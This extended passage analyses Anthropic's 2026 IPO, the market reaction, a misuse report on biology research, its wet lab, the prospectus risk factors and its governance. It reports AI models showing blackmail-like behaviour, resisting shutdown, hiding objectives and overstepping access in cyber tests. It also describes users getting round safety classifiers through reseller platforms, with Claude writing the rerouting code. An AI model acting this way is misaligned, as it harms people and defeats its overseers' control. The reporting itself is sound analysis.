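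Listing could also make a company less open. In September Hubinger was able to post about the missing alignment plan under his own name. Once the shares trade, a post like that could move the price or become evidence in a shareholder's lawsuit, so company lawyers have a reason to discourage it. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) raised a related concern, that investors' demands could conflict with warnings from inside the industry. On balance, a listing makes a lab more open about its money and management but reveals much less about how dangerous its models are, which was the subject of the September alarms.

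### Liability, regulation and the case for waiting

Primack gave the opposing case one sentence, writing that people on social media had suggested that Anthropic might want to wait because of new questions about product liability and regulation.

Product liability is a manufacturer's legal responsibility for harm its product causes. A manufacturer is often in a weaker position if it knew of a danger and sold the product anyway, so anyone who sued Anthropic over damage done by Claude could quote the recent warnings from Hubinger and Amodei. Those warnings were mostly about future models, which would limit their use in a case about a current one.

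The uncertainty over regulation was at least as great. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) described growing support for new rules and President Trump's resistance to a slowdown. Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, while Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Investors buying in October could not know which of them would prevail, and the outcome might greatly change the shares' value.

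These are better reasons for a cautious price and a frank prospectus than for a delay. Congress might take years to pass a law, and courts might take as long to decide how liability applies to AI agents, so Anthropic could not have expected these questions to be settled by the spring. If it had waited, Anthropic would still have had to pay for any harm Claude did, and its existing investors would have borne the whole loss instead of sharing it with new ones. The important thing for buyers was that the company described these risks honestly before they bought shares.

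### Share prices

Primack thought that only "a major unwinding of the AI trade", in which investors rush to sell their AI shares, could change Anthropic's course. Banks price the shares of a company that is going public partly by comparing it with similar companies that already trade. If those companies' shares fall sharply, the company going public has to sell its own for less or wait for a recovery.

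No such collapse happened in September. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.8% in the week Coxon resigned, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026). The index's four-day losing streak had begun before he posted anything, and the article linked Friday's recovery to oil prices and inflation.

The reaction to Amodei's essay was clearer. On September 14 the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, and the Nasdaq composite fell 0.6% after recovering from a deeper loss. Individual AI companies did worse, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.4% and SpaceX lost 2%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%, though Altman had also delayed OpenAI's IPO.

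Primack wrote that it was hard to separate the effect of the AI news from that of oil prices and interest rates. Oil had come close to $110 a barrel that morning, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had briefly passed 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Either would normally push most shares down. But more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, and the pattern of gains and losses fit the AI explanation better. Chipmakers, which profit from the AI race, fell. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which could save money if the race slowed, were up that morning. Software companies that investors had feared AI would replace also gained, with Autodesk up 7.8% and Intuit up 5.5%. Investors seem to have taken the call for a slowdown seriously enough to move money between companies, but not enough to abandon AI.

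Investors did not rush to sell in the following days. On Thursday the S&P 500 had its best day in six weeks, which AP's *US stocks rally to their best day in 6 weeks* (2026) attributed to cheaper oil and a calmer bond market. The index still ended the week lower, its second weekly loss in a row. AP's *Wall Street drifts lower as bond yields rise and oil prices swing* (2026) attributed Friday's mixed result to bond yields and oil.

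AI shares had worse periods before Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq composite lost 2.1% on October 16 as large technology companies fell (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026*, 2026). Another sell-off followed in early November, but the market had regained nearly all of that loss by November 11 (Choe, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading the following week.

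## September 10 to 20: the bioweapons report and Anthropic's biology laboratory

On September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic announced that it had closed the accounts of scientists whose biological research it could not confirm was harmless. On September 18, Reuters reported that the company had built its own biology laboratory. Anthropic was training its models to help run experiments while warning that AI could help people make biological weapons.

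The announcement was one chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how people misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The other chapters are about hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities into other models.

### The five cases

The biology chapter describes five cases. All the users were working scientists, or people serving them, in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries, and did not say that anyone intended harm.

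In May, Anthropic's biological safety classifier, a program that scans conversations and stops those that look dangerous, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. When Claude refused a question, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that redirected biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

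Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not block the request.

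The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both researchers worked in state-supported programmes and described mostly medical goals, such as new painkillers. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what some of the substances were.

McPhillips's CNN report was titled *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, and the New York Times used a similar headline. "Blocked" overstates what the safeguards did, because in most of the cases Anthropic cut off people's access after Claude had already helped them. The classifier stopped the first request and kept the bird flu researcher from using the better models. But Opus 5 finished the third researcher's application, and Anthropic admitted that the work on venoms and toxins went ahead "largely unimpeded".

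### Why intent is hard to judge

Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had also read the report, told the Times that it supported concerns about bad actors secretly using AI to make pathogens.

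Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme. He said that studying the pathogens was not suspicious, because they currently threatened public health in parts of the world. He added that armed forces, including those of the United States, also pay for research on infectious diseases to protect their troops.

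Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber called the researchers weapons developers, but Anthropic had not. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Klein still found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

The uncertainty arises because much of biology is dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Someone developing a vaccine may ask Claude the same questions about a virus as someone developing a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* pointed out that a user can also split a dangerous project into dozens of requests that each look innocent.

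Even an honest answer from the researcher might not reveal whether a project is meant to produce weapons. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Koblentz said he would judge a project by the researcher's earlier publications, the institution and its funding, and any other evidence of a weapons programme in that country. A conversation with a chatbot rarely includes all of this information.

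The researchers' efforts to hide are the most suspicious behaviour described in the report. They used resellers, disguised their locations and sometimes obscured the purpose of their work. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but added that scientists may simply want the best tools for their careers. Another biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the researchers could be legitimate scientists seeking the same help that American and European colleagues could get openly.

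Anthropic said it banned the accounts in both the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional limits. That broke its rules whatever the research was for, so the company did not have to decide what the scientists intended. But location is a poor indicator of intent. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The regional limits would not have flagged a scientist with bad intentions in a country where Claude is available.

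Some readers doubted the whole account. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic had once again made claims that "cannot be verified". That is largely true, since outsiders can't examine the conversations. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, which is a weaker check than reviewing the evidence behind it. But Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names, because publishing them could have endangered people who had done nothing wrong.

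Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and making them public. He was more worried that it had done so voluntarily, because no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks. Without such a requirement, a company could avoid this kind of publicity by not looking for misuse.

### Fewer interventions and a scheme for vetted researchers

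In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled scientist with dangerous research. The company could no longer promise the same of its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with stricter safeguards. These restrict a wide range of questions about dual-use biology and also stop people with legitimate questions.

In August Anthropic changed its safeguards and cut interventions on harmless biology questions by about 85%. Suppose people ask Claude a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that stops 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Cutting the false alarms by 85%, with nothing else changed, would leave about 1,500. Roughly one alarm in sixteen would then be real, and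 scientists would meet fewer refusals while investigators wasted less time.

However, the 85% figure covers only harmless questions. It does not show whether the safeguards still stopped as many dangerous ones, and a company could get the same result by making a classifier less sensitive to everything. Deciding which questions count as harmless can also be difficult, as the five cases show.

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that no classifier could allow all beneficial work while stopping all harmful work, because the text of a question does not reliably reveal the user's intent. It wrote that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" was through programmes for trusted users. Weber also wanted to limit access to trusted researchers. *Claude accelerates protein design* had said that Anthropic's most capable model blocked life science research tasks, and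 that launching an access programme for scientists was one of the company's highest priorities.

Such a scheme would let Anthropic consider the evidence that Koblentz asked for, including a researcher's employer, past work and funding. It would exclude most people who rely on false identities and resellers, but it would work less well against a real scientist at a respected institution whose government intended to misuse the results. The bird flu researcher worked in an institutional setting that Anthropic considered credible. The Biopreparat scientists who did not know the purpose of their work could have passed an interview by answering honestly. Anthropic would therefore still have to monitor how approved researchers used the models.

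The scheme would also let Anthropic sell its best biology tools to drug companies and universities without offering them to everyone. The company's conclusion that restricted access was the only safe option therefore suited its business, though this does not make the safety argument wrong.

### The laboratory in the Bay Area

On September 18, Reuters reported that Anthropic had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments with biological or chemical materials, in the San Francisco Bay Area (republished by Geo News as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme*, 2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters about the lab, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed it in an interview on September 15.

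Kauderer-Abrams said the final test in biology "is still and will be for a while in real lab work". A computer model can predict that a molecule will attach to a protein, for example, but someone has to make the molecule and see whether it does. He compared Anthropic's approach to that of most biotech companies, which do some experiments themselves and leave others to outside partners. He said Anthropic could do some things much faster "in our own hands" and also wanted firsthand experience of biology, but still outsourced work when that was more efficient.

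An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically" and declined to elaborate. Elsewhere, Anthropic says its science work includes internal research in drug development and molecular biology, so the lab may serve several kinds of project. The company has not made clear which diseases it is working on or how far the work has progressed.

Anthropic's plan to build the lab was already public when Reuters wrote that the company had set it up "quietly". Earlier in the year, *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), in the trade publication SynBioBeta, had reported on a conference discussion with Kauderer-Abrams. The company had also advertised for a biochemist and for someone to expand its purchasing and operations. Reuters added confirmation that the lab existed and was already doing experiments, and its report came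 when far more people were paying attention to Anthropic.

### The biology business

The lab was a small part of Anthropic's work in life sciences. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the field was already one of the company's biggest areas of investment, in both staff and resources. In February, Anthropic had announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the institutes' scientists were using agents based on Claude to analyse and label data and to coordinate research, tasks that can make a project take years.

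Anthropic also bought a startup, Coefficient Bio, to help it build tools for drug development. The media reported a price of about $400 million in Anthropic stock. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but would not comment on the price. It also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, to its board.

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a software product for researchers, and announced plans to run its own drug programmes. Kauderer-Abrams said these would cover preclinical work, which precedes human trials, in areas that traditional drug companies did not find financially attractive. Anthropic had not taken on human trials, which can last years and which most drugs fail. Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had worked for years towards its first trials and had postponed them until the end of 2026.

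In August Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI models to operate laboratory equipment. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that an experiment often needs several instruments to act in a fixed order, and researchers usually write a script by hand to coordinate them. With the standard, Claude can write and run these scripts, detect when an experiment goes wrong and correct it. Anthropic developed the standard with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of several organisations testing it.

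One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted Claude to direct robots that carry out experiments with little human involvement. Deutscher inferred that the new lab would probably use the Model Hardware Standard for this. Kauderer-Abrams said only that automating lab work with AI was in its "very early innings".

### Safety and oversight of the lab

Neither Reuters nor Deutscher reported an accident or a breach of safety rules at the lab. That is weak evidence that the lab is safe, because journalists had only just learned of it and outsiders knew little about what happened inside. The concern about physical safety was therefore about what might go wrong, whereas Claude's hacking had already affected real organisations.

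The risk from the lab depends mainly on what it handles. American guidelines divide biological laboratories into four safety levels. The lowest is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and the highest is for deadly pathogens that often have no treatment. A lab that designs and tests proteins can do much of its work at the lower levels. It is unclear what level Anthropic's lab operates at or what materials it keeps. Federal law requires any lab, public or private, to register before holding the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but nothing in the coverage suggested that Anthropic wanted to work with them.

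Under the plan to let Claude control laboratory equipment, it might mistake a real experiment for a simulation. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while repeatedly stating that they were in a simulation. The same mistake in a laboratory could lead Claude to ruin an experiment, damage equipment or mix the wrong materials. That is an inference from a different kind of task, and a laboratory robot can do far less damage than an agent on the open internet if people control which materials it can reach. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the company considered human oversight and involvement essential for safety. The company did not explain who approves an experiment, which steps a person must check or how someone would stop Claude in the middle of one.

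### Practical laboratory skill in the models

A bigger concern is that the models might learn the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in the laboratory. Without it, scientists have long found it difficult to repeat an experiment from a written description, and untrained people have found it harder to misuse published research. An AI model that can work out why an experiment failed might supply some of that knowledge to a vaccine researcher or to someone planning an attack.

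Models were already good at this kind of troubleshooting before Anthropic's lab became public. *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (Chow, TIME, 2025) describes a study in which AI models outperformed virologists with doctorates at solving practical laboratory problems. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a Brazilian university and SecureBio, which Anthropic later chose as an outside evaluator. The study tested only whether models could answer questions about experiments, which is easier than carrying them out.

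Anthropic had newer evidence from its own tests of protein design. Many drugs work by attaching to a harmful protein, so an early step in drug development is finding a molecule that binds tightly to that protein. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the company had the model design 12 such molecules. Deutscher reported a success rate of 50%, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Twelve is a small sample, but a method with a 15% success rate would produce six or more successes in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. The comparison is rough because the usual rate varies with the target protein. The test measured design skill and showed little about how well the model could run an experiment.

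The lab could increase the models' practical skill if Anthropic trains them on what happens there. The company has said that it builds environments where models practise scientific work, but not whether it uses results from its own lab in them. If it does, Claude could learn from failed experiments that nobody publishes. That would be one of the lab's main advantages for medicine, but would also make access to the model more sensitive.

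Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that Anthropic was "always balancing these things", trying to improve the models in ways that would speed up the development of medicines while limiting the risk by being careful about how it made them available. This approach is coherent, and the stricter safeguards on Fable 5 and the plan for vetted access are both examples of it. But it relies on controls that the September report had shown people could get around. None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which is some evidence that tighter restrictions work. However, the chikungunya platform's operator returned within days of the ban, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other routes.

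Anthropic's restraint would also have limited effect if other developers released equally capable models without such controls. When Claude refused questions, the platform in the first case already sent them to a more permissive model. This weakens the case that Anthropic's lab adds much danger of its own and supports Inglesby's argument that the rules should apply to every developer.

### Drug companies' data

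Anthropic plans to develop drugs while selling its services to some of the world's largest drug companies, including Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. According to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of the Reuters article, the two unnamed sources said that Anthropic faced a "trust problem" because customers might worry that it would learn from their competing work.

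A drug company that uses Claude to analyse experiments may have to show it secrets, such as which proteins the company is targeting and which molecules have failed. Even a list of failures could save a competitor years of work. Novartis competes with several of these customers and its chief executive sits on Anthropic's board, so they have a further reason to ask who can see their information. Neither Reuters nor Deutscher reported that Anthropic had misused a customer's data or passed any to Novartis.

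Anthropic told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Its promise to work on diseases that the industry neglects supports this, since drug companies lose little if Anthropic develops a drug they never meant to make. Deutscher suggested that Anthropic might act as a supplier, licensing its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself.

The separation is less clear in the science. Kauderer-Abrams also hoped that AI would help to treat conditions that researchers had considered "undruggable", partly through antibodies that act on two or three targets at once. Large drug companies work on such antibodies too. A method that Anthropic develops for a rare disease could therefore help it with a common and profitable one, and Anthropic's plans could change if a discovery proved to be worth billions.

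Customers can write limits on the use of their data into their contracts. They also need to know whether the staff who handle their accounts are separate from those who choose Anthropic's own drug targets, and whether an outsider checks that separation. These questions are ordinary when a supplier starts doing the same work as its customers, and the answers affect Anthropic's revenue more than public safety.

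### How the coverage tied biology to the listing

Reuters wrote that the lab came at "an extraordinary time for the company". It mentioned the warnings of extinction, the bioweapons report and Amodei's call for a slowdown, and then said that Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Two days later, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) made the same connection in the subheading of *Anthropic’s Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount*: "Meanwhile, Anthropic goes forward ..." The connection is that these events were happening at the same time.

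In an essay published by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the warnings from people in AI were a ploy to hype the technology's powers "ahead of an IPO valuation". She did not know, but guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle of it all".

The bioweapons report is poor evidence for such a ploy. Anthropic had published similar reports on misuse in March, August and November 2025, before it filed for an IPO. Anthropic also told investors in the bioweapons report that banned users had come back within days and that Claude had helped with work the company found worrying. A marketing department would probably have left that out, although a reader could still take the report as an advertisement, since it shows scientists going to great lengths to use Claude. Anthropic later listed biology among the risk factors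 in its prospectus.

There is also no evidence that the report or the lab delayed the sale. Reuters reported on September 4, in a story that Ya Libnan links to, that the IPO launch was shifting towards mid-October. This was before Coxon resigned and before either piece of biology news came out.

Funding is a more substantial link between the IPO and the biology lab. Reuters wrote that the IPO would help to pay for AI development, and life sciences were one of Anthropic's largest investments, so buyers of the shares would be helping to finance the biology programme. The coverage did not include the lab's cost or its share of the proceeds.

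Anthropic had also reportedly presented biology to investors in August as a way to ease the public backlash against AI. One of Reuters' sources said the drug programme had a similar aim, to produce results before Anthropic's staff and the public lost faith that AI was worth the harm it might do. Kauderer-Abrams said the life sciences offered by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. Amodei also had a personal motive, because his father had died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. These motives could all be sincere, but if Anthropic was relying on biology to restore trust in AI, an accident in its lab or a weapon made with Claude's help would have done it more harm than a failed drug.

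## October 2026: what the prospectus told investors about safety

Anthropic published its prospectus on Monday, October 26, six weeks after Axios reported that the uproar would not slow the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would list its Class A shares on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, but it had not yet decided how many to sell or at what price. Its road show could begin no earlier than November 10 under the 15-day rule.

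In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. It reported a net loss of almost $81 billion, but most of that was an accounting effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained that Anthropic had to revalue notes that convert into shares because its stock had risen in value.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarised the third-quarter results, which the company added on November 2. Revenue had risen to almost $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented computers at short notice and at high prices. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz put its cash at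 $131 billion, enough to pay its bills for some time, but commitments on this scale make it hard for the company to keep a new product off the market for long.

### How to read a risk factor

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material risks of buying the shares, in passages called risk factors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's.

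A risk factor typically describes something that could go wrong and how it would hurt the company. Even Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures ends with the words "could adversely affect our business".

The rules do not ask companies to say how likely a risk is, and companies rarely do. Their lawyers also have good reason to include remote dangers, because investors who lose money can sue over a serious risk that was left out but don't sue over a warning that never came true. Specific warnings also help a company in court if shareholders later complain that it was too optimistic. Anthropic's warning of a catastrophe is therefore not an admission that it considers one likely. The word count doesn't measure the danger either. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ranked second in Mills's chart with 50,400 words, although nobody accuses it of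 endangering humanity.

The tense of the verbs is often more informative. When Anthropic writes that something "has" happened, it is stating a fact rather than a possibility. A company can mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a case against Alphabet, which had referred investors to general warnings about security flaws after finding one in its social network Google+.

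### Catastrophe and misbehaving models

Headlines quoted the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is more guarded. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks without proper safeguards, oversight and security. It did not make clear in that sentence whether it shared those concerns. In September, Evan Hubinger had said plainly that he and his colleagues shared them.

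Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk in the prospectus only briefly and in the passive voice, and had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. If so, that counts against the theory that Anthropic talks about doom to raise its share price, because the prospectus, its main document for investors, was less alarming about extinction than Anthropic's staff had been on X. But cautious lawyers could also have chosen that wording, so it is weak evidence of what the executives believe.

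*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could provoke a public backlash and sweeping new rules that would hurt its business. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was already a mild example of this.

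Anthropic was more direct about the faults of existing models. According to Mills, it disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. Models had also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore introduce weaknesses into the training of its successors, and agents might work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

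The company also told investors about the four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, which agrees with its September assessment. The assessment's other main finding was that the models had pursued those tasks recklessly, and an investor worried about accidents needed to know that too.

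Those incidents were already public, but another disclosure may have been new. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revealed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. The delay may have been caused by one of the pauses Anthropic had already described, in April and after the July incidents.

### Biology, staff and public criticism

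In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to malicious actors seeking to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expected the same of future models. Its September report on misuse had been more tentative. The company also admitted in the prospectus that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them, as the five biology cases had shown.

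Anthropic gave the usual warning that it might fail to keep key staff. More unusually, Nolan's article listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks. Anthropic also wrote that influential politicians had already criticized its policy positions and its executives' statements.

Neither Ortutay nor Mills mentioned a passage naming Jacob Coxon, the wet lab or the attack on Hugging Face. The 335-page document may still contain one, since a news article can cover only a little of it. But Anthropic may not have had to name them. The departure of one researcher after a few months would hardly change a reasonable investor's view of a company this large. The lab was a small part of its work in life sciences, and OpenAI was responsible for the attack. Anthropic's general warnings about concerns within the company, biological misuse and accidents at other labs also covered many of the same risks.

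### Slower releases and self-improvement

Investors also needed to know whether Amodei's call for a slower pace would delay Anthropic's products. The company acknowledged that its success depended on developing the best models, and that their capabilities might advance faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei had publicly set the same condition for slowing down in September.

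The prospectus is harder to reconcile with what Amodei wrote about recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", another name for this. By his account, the company also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. Amodei had urged great caution about self-improvement in September, and in November he asked for legal limits on it. These positions are compatible if Anthropic believes it has to race until a law restrains everyone, but then anyone who bought the shares was paying for a plan that the chief executive wanted the government to restrict.

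In the November amendment, Rijo found new text in which Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for deciding which safety measures its models need, and meeting it could trigger additional measures. The warning is unusual because most risk factors don't indicate when the harm might occur.

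### Political backlash

Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) collected the main passages. The company said it might face "disproportionate regulatory action", enforcement that similar rivals might escape, investigations, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It did not name President Trump, who had called Amodei a "perfect little angel" during a verbal attack in September. The company said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

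Investors had more evidence of political risk than of any other safety-related danger, because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The company warned that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation even if it won, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. It also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls. Nolan also listed nationalisation among the political risks, a concern similar to the fear of a government stake that some investors had expressed in September.

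### Safety as a selling point

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic presented safety as good for business. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", created largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The company also listed its culture among its core advantages, saying that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" there. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story from September 29 based on an early copy of the filing, had already quoted that phrase. Ortutay wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, was in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company attracts business customers by stressing its concern for safety.

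The claim is plausible for some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak its data, so research that makes Claude more reliable also makes it easier to sell. But customers rarely notice precautions against rare disasters, except when a classifier refuses a reasonable request, as Anthropic knew from customer complaints.

The risk factor about capabilities outrunning safety measures also describes a conflict between the two goals. Mills connected it to critics' existing worry that investors would press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors at the expense of its safety commitments. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, shareholders who believed that safety and capability always support each other may be surprised the first time Anthropic gives up a lot of revenue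 as a precaution.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected more broadly that Anthropic had said little about the risks to people other than investors. Chakravorti traced the prospectus back to the railway manias and proposed a second prospectus for AI. This objection fairly describes what a prospectus is for, but it understates what this one contained. Anthropic did write about weapons, surveillance states and the concentration of wealth and power, though the disclosure rules did not require it to estimate the harm to people who owned no shares.

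### Who controls the company

On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company calls its governance structure "novel". It has five classes of stock with different powers:

| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters |
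| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Classes F, T and E give their holders power but no claim on the company's money. The founders' 50.1% comes from a single Class F share, so it does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Anthropic can therefore issue more Class A stock without weakening their control.

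The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four of them control the vote, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, but Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

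Outside shareholders cannot win a contested vote for any of the board's seven seats. The Class F and Class A shareholders together elect three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the founders control that vote. The trust elects the other four. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

Anthropic also remains a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, changing a company's charter normally requires both board approval and a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders could not remove that purpose by themselves. The founders and directors have more say over it, and the company has reworded it since 2021.

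### If shareholders opposed a delay

Suppose that in spring 2027 Anthropic finishes a new model, discovers in testing that it deceives its overseers, and postpones its release for six months. A rival releases its own model, Anthropic's share price falls by a third, and every outside shareholder wants the new Claude on sale immediately.

The shareholders could not order its release. Under Delaware law, the directors run the business, and a shareholder vote on this kind of question would normally be only advisory. Outside shareholders would lose that vote even if they owned every Class A share and voted together, because they would have 49.9% of the votes against the founders' 50.1%. They would lose a contest for the three directors by the same margin, and they have no vote on the other four. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would face the same obstacle.

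Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation in Delaware can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any large fund could meet that requirement. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal stake, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A decision to delay releasing a deceptive model would easily pass that test.

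The shareholders would have a better case if executives had told them the release was on schedule while knowing the model had failed its tests. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. That warning would help Anthropic defend the delay, but it would not excuse a false statement about the schedule. If the shareholders won, they would probably receive money, and the model would stay unreleased.

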